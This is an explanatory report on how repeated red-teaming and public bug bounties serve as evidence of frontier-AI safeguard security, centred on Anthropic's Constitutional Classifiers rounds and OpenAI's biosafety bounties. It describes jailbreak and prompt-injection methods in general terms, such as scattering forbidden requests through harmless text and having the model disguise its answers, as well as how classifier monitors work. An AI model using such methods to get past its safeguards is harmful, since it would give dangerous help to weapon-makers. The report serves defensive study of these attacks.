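# Repeated red-teaming and public bug bounties as security assurance for frontier AI

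## What repeated testing can and cannot show about security

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, sell access to them, and pay people to attack them. Some attackers are staff or contractors, some work for government institutes, and others are strangers who respond to a public offer of money. The companies use the attackers' reports to repair their systems. They also cite the reports as security assurance, meaning evidence that security measures work against the attackers they are meant to stop. A testing programme that works well for one of these purposes can work badly for the other, because each requires a different kind of test.

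### Three things to attack

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Few users have access to the weights. Most use the model through an endpoint, such as a chat application or a programming interface that accepts outside requests. The developer adds safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from giving harmful help through the endpoint. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, checks who holds an account, and runs classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as dangerous.

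Testers who target a model's safeguards look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to give help the safeguards should have blocked. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, but programmes set the threshold differently. In Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, a method counts as universal if it gets the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares several developers' models, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one area of misuse. Counts of universal jailbreaks from two programmes may therefore not be comparable.

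The software around the model is a separate target. It includes the applications, the accounts, the stored conversations and the tools a model can use, and it can have the same bugs as any other software. It matters more as developers turn models into agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes agents, and robots built on the models, in its definition of frontier AI. Agents also brought a new weakness called prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or an email that makes an agent reading it act against its user's wishes.

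The model's weights are another target. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers or account checks, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Theft is not an issue for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A good result on one target does not carry over to another. For example, excellent classifiers do not stop an intruder who has the password to the server that stores the weights.

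### Red teams, bounties and disclosure policies

Red-teaming is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation used the same colours in Cold War simulations for the US government. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified computer systems, and companies later hired similar groups.

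In computer security, a red team tries to get into a company's network, trick its staff and sometimes walk into its buildings. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, AI developers have used "red-teaming" more narrowly, to mean searching for inputs that make a model misbehave. Majumdar and his co-authors complain that this usage has crowded out the older one, so that testers study the model and neglect the product, the organisation and the people around it. Readers therefore have to find out which kind of testing a developer means by "extensive red-teaming".

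A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws and report them privately. Netscape offered one for a test version of its web browser in 1995, and large software companies now run them routinely. A vulnerability disclosure policy sets out how to report a flaw, with or without payment. Many policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within the stated rules. A hired red team has a brief, a schedule and often special access, and it reports failed attacks as well as successful ones. Bounty hunters choose their own hours and methods, and the company usually hears from them only when an attack works.

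### Why results go out of date

A test result covers one version of a system, on one date, and the attack methods its testers knew. Developers replace models every few months and adjust classifiers in between. A new feature such as web browsing gives attackers a route that did not exist when the testers finished. Attackers also publish new methods, and the models they use to automate attacks improve.

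Newer versions of a model may be less robust than older ones, so an old test result may not serve as a floor. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models with two kinds of automated attack, using 7,826 harmful requests for each. One attack wraps a request in persuasive language and makes a single attempt. The other searches through many phrasings and refines them according to the target's replies. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, from five companies, rated the answer harmful. The attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5, and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. About two thirds of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 came from the persuasion attack, whose success rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%, while the searching attack's rose from 5.02%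 to 8.75%. Franco notes that the attacks on Fable 5.1 used a newer attacking model, so part of the rise may reflect a better attacker. Real attackers can upgrade too, so an old result may still understate the current risk.

A fixed collection of attacks also becomes outdated as attackers devise new ones. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) applied known jailbreak techniques to eight open-weight models and found that unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack. They invented no new attacks, which makes the test easier to repeat but leaves out whatever attackers devise next. They also kept the attack set secret, partly so that developers could not tune their models to it. Regulators have recognised that test results go out of date. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code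 of practice has developers repeat their risk assessment until the risk is acceptable and keep evaluating after release.

### What 300 failures prove

Suppose testers make n attempts to get past a safeguard and every one fails. Let p be the true chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would turn up only one time in twenty:

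(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 failed attempts in a row, the bound is about 1%. This result is compatible with a safeguard that lets through one attempt in a hundred, but it is fairly strong evidence against one that lets through many more.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial records no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule and warns that "zero events" does not show that a drug never causes the harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI testing. Kaur works at a security vendor's research lab, but the calculations are simple enough for anyone to check. The table shows the bound alongside the chance, based on Kaur's figures, that a safeguard with a known leak passes a test without a failure.

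| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a clean result if 1 attempt in 1,000 works | Chance of a clean result if 1 in 10,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.7% | 60.7% |

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives harmful help once in a thousand tries would more likely than not produce no failures on it. Kaur does not conclude that such tests are worthless. When the rate that matters is around 1%, a clean run on 520 prompts is good evidence, and better evidence than a single observed failure would be in the other direction. But 520 prompts are too few for rare and catastrophic harms. To rule out a rate of one in 100,000 at the same standard, testers would need about 300,000 independent attempts.

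Test attempts are also often not independent. Testers often write one template and vary the wording, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. With 25 variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, Kaur's correction reduces the effective sample to about 29% of the nominal one. Three hundred attempts then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%.

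### Why the bound does not carry over to real attackers

Even a correct bound applies only to a single attempt, and an attacker can make many. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 63% after a hundred attempts and 95% after three hundred. So even if 300 test attempts all fail, the safeguard could still be one that would very probably fail within the next 300 attempts of the same kind. The bound offers little assurance unless the defender tests far more attempts than an attacker can make, and software makes it easy to make many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) adds that some attack methods gain much faster from repetition than others, so comparing methods after one attempt can give the wrong ranking of their danger after many.

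Attackers also read each refusal and change their next attempt accordingly, rather than drawing attempts at random from the testers' list. Defences that hold against fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt in this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports breaking 12 published defences fully or substantially. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences with low failure rates on a standard prompt-injection test failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attackers.

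When attackers adapt, their attempts are no longer independent, so Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last reply. If ten separate experts run such campaigns and all fail, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance that the next comparable expert succeeds is about 26%. After a single failed campaign, the bound is 95%, which is too high to be useful. The same applies to red teams that attack a company's network, where a firm that commissions two operations a year will not collect a useful sample.

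Expert campaigns can provide stronger evidence than these bounds suggest if the testers know their own success rates. Suppose a team would break a weak safeguard nine times in ten and a strong one only once in ten. If that team fails to break a safeguard, the odds that the safeguard is weak fall by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts would need roughly 4,400 clean results to match this, if a weak safeguard let through one prompt in a thousand and a strong one half as many. But if the team would also break the strong safeguard 85% of the time, its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To learn which kind of team they have hired, developers would have to have it attack a reference system with a known weakness and publish how often it succeeded. Kaur finds that almost no developers publish that rate.

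No correction of this sort accounts for attackers who learn from each other. The formula treats p as a constant, but p jumps when someone posts a working method. Other users can simply copy a universal jailbreak that may have taken one person weeks of skilled work to find. The problem is worse for model weights, because a single theft is enough and no later repair undoes it. More generally, finding no failures on the testers' inputs places no limit on failures with other inputs unless one assumes that the two sets are similar, which is the assumption most likely to fail against an inventive attacker.

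### Finding flaws and measuring security

Testing is still useful for finding flaws. A developer who receives the steps to reproduce a jailbreak can confirm and fix it without knowing how the tester found it or how many other attempts failed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red-teaming was traditionally used to find and describe weaknesses, and that people have only more recently used it to produce percentages and rank systems by them.

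Anyone deciding whether to release a model needs a measurement, which must meet conditions that a search for flaws can ignore. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, name two: the numbers being compared must refer to the same kind of quantity, and the procedure must actually measure that quantity. Published success rates often fail to meet the first condition because one study scores a single attempt per request and another takes the best of many. The second isn't met when, for instance, an automated judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the testers' backgrounds, their instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can also significantly change a red team's results.

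A bug bounty may uncover dozens of serious flaws and still leave the company unable to say how secure the product is, because nobody counted the failed attempts. A lack of reports is just as hard to interpret. The system may be strong, but it is also possible that the reward is too small, the rules are too narrow, or someone found a flaw and sold it elsewhere.

Fixing flaws also makes test results harder to interpret. Each fix creates a new version, so earlier results no longer strictly apply, and some fixes improve the results more than they improve security. In tests by Maple and colleagues, three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. These models may have been unusually robust, or they may have learned to recognise the form of known jailbreaks and refuse them regardless of content, which would do little against an unfamiliar one. The researchers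 don't rule out either explanation, or errors in the scoring.

To measure security, a programme would have to report at least how many independent trials it ran, what it counted as a trial, and how many succeeded. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), records universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, so a pass or fail alone is also of little help. Some testers have therefore begun to measure how much expert time or money it takes to break a system, which can still distinguish between two systems that can both be broken.

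## Anthropic's bounties for breaking its safety classifiers, 2024–2026

Since 2024 Anthropic has repeatedly paid outsiders to attack Constitutional Classifiers, a defence meant to stop people from getting its Claude models' help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published figures for several of the rounds, so readers can track how the defence changed under attack, but only roughly, because the company also changed the questions, rewards and rules.

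The largest rewards have always been for universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Constitutional Classifiers*. A novice trying to make a weapon would need detailed and reliable answers to nearly every question, because the process takes many steps and a novice cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one. One leaked answer would not help much. The argument is weaker for a trained chemist who is stuck on a single step.

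### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English that permits some topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbids others, such as purifying restricted chemicals. Anthropic's researchers gave the rules to a model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, and had it write questions and answers for every category. They made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. They also added harmless material from contractors so that the classifiers would learn what to let through. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new training data without waiting for real cases of misuse.

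The researchers used this data to train two filters. The input classifier checks the user's message and can block it before Claude answers. The output classifier checks Claude's answer as it appears. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. To train it, the researchers labelled whole answers and had the classifier predict the label from every partial answer. Nobody can take back text that a user has already read, so during training they gradually switched from using the estimate at each token to using the highest estimate so far.

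Anthropic chooses the threshold at which its classifiers block content. A lower threshold catches more jailbreaks but also blocks more harmless requests, so a claim that nobody broke a classifier means little without the classifier's refusal rate.

### The private round

Anthropic announced the first bounty on the classifiers in August 2024, before releasing them, and ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. About 800 people applied. Anthropic invited 405, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and counted as active the 183 who sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. It described the system's architecture to participants, gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many of the questions the jailbreak got the model to answer.

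To grade the reports, the researchers had an unguarded model answer the ten questions and compiled a list of key facts for each question from its answers. A jailbreak passed a question if its answer scored at least half the unguarded model's average score on that list. For most of the programme, participants could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports passed all ten questions, although nine passed more than six. A stricter standard required as much detail as the unguarded model gave. Under that standard, no report passed more than five questions, and the best participant passed six across all their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that participants worked for 4,720 hours over two months, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Anthropic's more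 cautious figure of "over 3,000 hours" comes from this estimate. The researchers calibrated it with participants' self-reported hours, which they warn may be too high.

One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic investigated and found a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The company didn't count the report because the classifier had worked. A real attacker would still have received the text, so the result of zero universal jailbreaks applies to the classifiers but not quite to the whole system.

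The most successful participants mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, either by rewording questions until they were nearly harmless or by getting Claude to write very long answers that happened to mention many of the listed facts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the evaluation was the weakest part of the system. The scores therefore overstate how dangerous some of the partial successes were. But the thousands of hours also include time that participants spent fooling the grader instead of attacking the classifiers.

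To relate the scores to real harm, the researchers modelled a weapons project as independent, equally hard steps and assumed the attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. The chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a ten-step project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They call the model illustrative, and its assumptions favour the defence, since a person who fails at one step can try another jailbreak or look elsewhere.

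The more serious problem was that this version of the classifiers refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The researchers had put robustness first and accepted the high refusal rate. The private round showed that the approach could resist many determined attackers, but the version tested refused too often to be sold as a product.

### Automated tests of a cheaper version

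Anthropic then built an updated version, for which it trained the classifiers from a smaller model, wrote a longer list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports a test with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%.

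The classifiers' drawbacks had also shrunk. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed to produce an answer by 23.7%.

The dataset included 5,681 attempts built from techniques that the researchers had kept out of the training data, which made the test harder than one using only familiar attacks. But they chose the thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in their jailbreak dataset, so the success rate may make the classifiers look somewhat better than they are. The 10,000 prompts were also fixed in advance, so the test did not cover attackers who adapt.

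### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The challenge had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons, and an automatic grader showed participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic offered no prize until the third day, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

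No one passed every level in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four entrants did, one of them a team of two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the second had to be given parts of the answer to the last question and changed substantially for some of the others. The other two entrants got answers to every question, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

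Anthropic reports that the 339 participants who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. All 13,960 users who tried the demonstration spent more than 10,000 hours on over 800,000 chats. Anthropic therefore paid about $15 per hour of testing if only the smaller group is counted, or at most $5.50 per hour if everyone is. The private round cost about $20 per hour on the central estimate, and between $13 and $29 across the confidence interval. A public contest can buy testing cheaply because most entrants earn nothing.

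| | Private round | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Refusals caused by the classifiers | About 44% of Claude.ai traffic | Probably about 0.38 percentage points |
| Participants | 183 active, out of 405 invited | 339 who passed a level, out of 13,960 users |
| Forbidden questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grader |
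| Top reward | $15,000 per report | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Estimated work | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

### Why one round held and the other did not

The largest difference between the two rounds is in the systems participants attacked. Anthropic does not state outright which classifiers guarded the public demonstration, but the updated version seems likely, because it also dealt with chemical weapons and had just become practical to use. If so, participants in the public round attacked a system that let through nearly all ordinary requests, while those in the private round faced one that blocked almost half. A filter that refuses so much gives attackers far fewer harmless-looking ways to get a forbidden answer.

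However, a more permissive, improved version of the classifiers resisted recorded attacks better than the older system. Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts from the private round against different defences. About 14% succeeded against a Claude model with only its ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even fewer succeeded against the improved version, which was built for the same four kinds of weapon and refused only about 1.74% of traffic. But participants had developed those attacks against the older system, and the researchers caution that nobody had yet tried to break the improved one. Some people did break it in the public demonstration.

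The rules also made the public round easier. Participants in the private round usually learned the result of a submission and got one more chance, whereas the grader in the public round gave feedback throughout. Anthropic points out that a real weapon-maker would have no such feedback and could test an answer only by following it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although normally it could have watched for accounts that kept triggering them and fixed the weakness. The grader wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% on one question, but Anthropic calculates that a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes.

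The participants and the prizes also differed. Anthropic screened the private participants for experience, but an open round is more likely to attract the rare person with exactly the right skill. Private participants could earn money from partial answers and got credit for an answer once it had half the detail of the unguarded model's, so they had little reason to push further. Sharma and colleagues accept that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. The public prizes went only to people who finished all eight levels. Since the system held for three days after Anthropic announced the prizes, money alone probably doesn't explain the result, though it may have kept the best attackers working.

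Chance could also explain the gap. If both systems were equally hard to break, and attackers found one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, the probability of finding none in 4,720 hours would be e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%. This figure is crude because hours of work are not independent trials, but it is too high for the two headline results, none and one, to prove that the second system was weaker. To find out, Anthropic would have had to test the same classifiers in both kinds of round.

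### The bounty of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic returned to a closed format, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of an updated, unreleased version of the classifiers, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). It invited people from the 2024 round as well as new applicants, and closed the programme on 18 May. The company was preparing its ASL-3 protections, the stricter safeguards its policy requires for more dangerous models. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 and moved the participants to a new bounty on that model. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks seen on social media and other public forums.

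Anthropic gave no results when it closed the round. They probably appear in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The oldest system in the paper guards the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a pair of input and output classifiers, and the researchers report top bounty rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each jailbreak.

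These jailbreaks show that invited participants could also break the classifiers. By then the system refused only 0.073% of ordinary traffic, so the result is consistent with the view that heavy refusals explained much of the classifiers' success in the private round of 2024. It does not prove that view, because the model, the questions and the rewards had also changed.

### The classifiers of 2026

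Further testing by Anthropic's researchers revealed two general weaknesses. Some attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless-looking material, which got it past the input classifier. Others had Claude disguise its answer, so that the output classifier, which could not see the question, could not recognise the content. Both methods also made Claude less capable. In a test with two such attacks, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The gap between the two scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced Claude's capability even less.

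Anthropic's first remedy was an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more to run than the old pair of classifiers. To save money, Anthropic added a small classifier in front that checks all traffic and sends only suspicious conversations to a larger one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not cause a refusal.

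In the final version a linear probe replaced the small classifier. While Claude writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to give a score for harmfulness. Claude has already done the expensive part of the work, so the probe adds almost nothing. For a medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues put the cost at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines two scores:

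final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The combination works better than either part alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to computing costs when used with Claude Opus 4.

Red-teamers attacked four successive versions of the classifiers for money. In the table, a serious break is a jailbreak that got the model to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions with half the detail of an unguarded model, and a universal one got it to answer all eight. Compute use is relative to the oldest version.

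| Version | Model guarded | Attack queries | Serious breaks | Universal jailbreaks | Serious breaks per 100,000 queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.87 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
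| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues report attempts as well as successes. They excluded queries from users whom the classifiers rarely blocked, since some people may have used the free access for purposes other than red-teaming. The rate of serious breaks fell by almost three quarters from the first version to the last, and the computation required fell by more than 96%.

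The saving is well established, but the gain in security is less certain because the last version faced far fewer attacks. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average. If breaks are independent, the chance of one or none would be about 12%. The expected number of universal jailbreaks is 1.1, so a test of this size would have found none in the oldest version about a third of the time. Testers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version, far fewer than in the private round in 2024.

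Changes to the rules strengthen the result somewhat. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and added a bonus for especially detailed answers. It also replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with the marking guides, for practice. These changes should have made universal jailbreaks easier to find or more worthwhile to look for, but bounty participants found none.

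In a footnote about the two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues disclose that expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty had recorded none in 569,000 queries. A bounty that finds no universal jailbreaks is therefore evidence about the people it attracts, and a well-equipped team may succeed much more often. The researchers recommend regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests, and they note that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks even when the classifiers are sound.

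### The standing programme

Anthropic now runs the bounty continuously. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) lists four aims: finding universal jailbreaks in deployed systems with ASL-3 protections, continuously assessing the safeguards, testing whether the company's monitoring detects attacks, and giving people one legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Accepted applicants get free access to the newest model with its current classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, on a sliding scale and at its sole discretion.

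A permanent programme suits the first aim well because participants always attack the system currently in use. The third aim is unusual for a bounty. If Anthropic already knows which accounts belong to testers, it can check whether its monitoring would have caught them, which it could not learn by counting successful jailbreaks.

For the second aim, continuous assessment, Anthropic can count failed attempts from its logs, as it did for the 2026 paper, but outsiders can't. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may reveal only that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to describe the questions, the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. This secrecy keeps dangerous questions and working attacks out of circulation, but leaves the public dependent on what Anthropic chooses to publish.

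A company that runs a reporting channel also has to respond to the reports. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relays a security researcher's complaint that bypasses he described in July still work and that Anthropic doesn't answer his emails. The complaint rests on the researcher's word and does not establish that the bypasses were universal or within the bounty's scope.

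The programme pays only for answers to a set of harmful questions about biology, and a jailbreak that works on just one kind of request earns little or nothing. In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went out of service because of a narrow jailbreak in another field, computer security.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners in defensive security. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5 cybersecurity classifiers, which redirect blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, according to Anthropic's system card, the technical report published with the release. Anthropic also reports there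 that its own staff and outsiders red-teamed the safeguards.

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using both models. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the order cited national security concerns. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

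Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a safeguard failure. It says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An AI hacker separately claimed a jailbreak shortly after the launch, but Anthropic said it was not a real one (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*).

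Anthropic disputes that the Amazon finding was serious. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and two from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

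By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. As in earlier rounds, the fix also had a drawback: the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, users had found the model too restrictive even before the change.

Extensive testing had not prevented any of this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that government bodies, private organisations and the company's own teams attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The Amazon report did not contradict this, because its method was narrow. The testers had mainly been asked whether anyone could broadly unlock the model's dangerous abilities, while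 the government acted on a single demonstration.

Anthropic responded with a new HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a draft scale for rating them. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic proposes five levels, from informational to critical, based on four scores. These rate how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can turn it into a working attack, and how easily others can discover it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it.

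A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools is rated informational, the lowest level, regardless of its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could be made to find the flaw before then would have been dangerous, but every scanner now detects it, so the same behaviour would score zero today. Going by Anthropic's description of the Amazon finding, it would also be rated informational, although the US government had considered it serious enough to restrict two models.

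## OpenAI's private bounty for biological safeguards

OpenAI began paying outsiders to attack its biological safeguards in July 2025, eleven months after Anthropic announced the first bounty on its classifiers. Both companies want to find universal jailbreaks before someone uses one to get help with a biological weapon. Anthropic has reported the hours spent, attempts made and successful attacks for several rounds, but OpenAI appears to have published no results for any of its rounds.

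OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding how much protection a model needs. A model reaches the framework's "High" threshold for biology if it could help novices make and use known biological or chemical threats. In June 2025, as its models approached this threshold, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing with outside experts. Its models have since become more capable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5% on a set of virology troubleshooting questions, compared with an average of 22.1% for human virologists.

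### The rounds so far

The first round covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got the agent to answer all of the company's ten questions on biological and chemical safety. The prompt had to work in a new conversation with no earlier messages. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000, and OpenAI could pay smaller sums for partial successes. Applicants submitted their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. OpenAI also invited biology red-teamers it had already vetted.

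OpenAI kept the ten questions, the prizes and the vetting for GPT-5, but the prompt now also had to succeed "without prompting moderation" (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). OpenAI did not define the phrase, which presumably means that the attack must not set off the systems that monitor conversations for dangerous content.

The next round came seven months later, with GPT-5.5. OpenAI seems to have run none for the models in between. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five, all on biology, dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts, and restricted the test to Codex Desktop, OpenAI's desktop application for programming. The application page gives no test dates, but heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* gives the test period as 28 April to 27 July 2026.

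On 9 July, before that window closed, OpenAI (2026) announced that the bounty would become a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. It doubled the top reward to $50,000, including for the 18 days that GPT-5.5 remained in scope. Applicants now give their name, affiliation and experience. The announcement mentions a "predefined biosafety challenge" but doesn't specify how many questions it contains or whether the earlier winning conditions still apply. OpenAI no longer limits the reward to the "first" universal jailbreak, so it may pay later finders.

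| Model | Winning condition | Top reward | Applications | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | One prompt, ten questions, clean chat | $25,000 | 17–29 July 2025 | From 29 July 2025, no stated end |
| GPT-5 | One prompt, ten questions, clean chat, no moderation triggered | $25,000 | 25 August–15 September 2025 | From 16 September 2025, no stated end |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop | One prompt, five questions, clean chat, no moderation triggered | $25,000, later $50,000 | 23 April–22 June 2026 | 28 April–27 July 2026 |
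| GPT-5.6 | A universal jailbreak that defeats the "predefined biosafety challenge" | $50,000 | Continuous since 9 July 2026 | Ongoing |

Participants in every round had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the first three rounds, the agreement explicitly covered all prompts, model answers, findings and communications.

### What outsiders cannot learn

Without published results, outsiders don't know whether anyone has won, how many people took part, how long they worked, how many questions the best attempt answered, or whether OpenAI fixed what they found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company wants to learn whether a reproducible universal jailbreak exists after release, so that it can respond quickly. The bounty can serve that purpose without publication, but it is then almost useless as evidence for anyone outside OpenAI.

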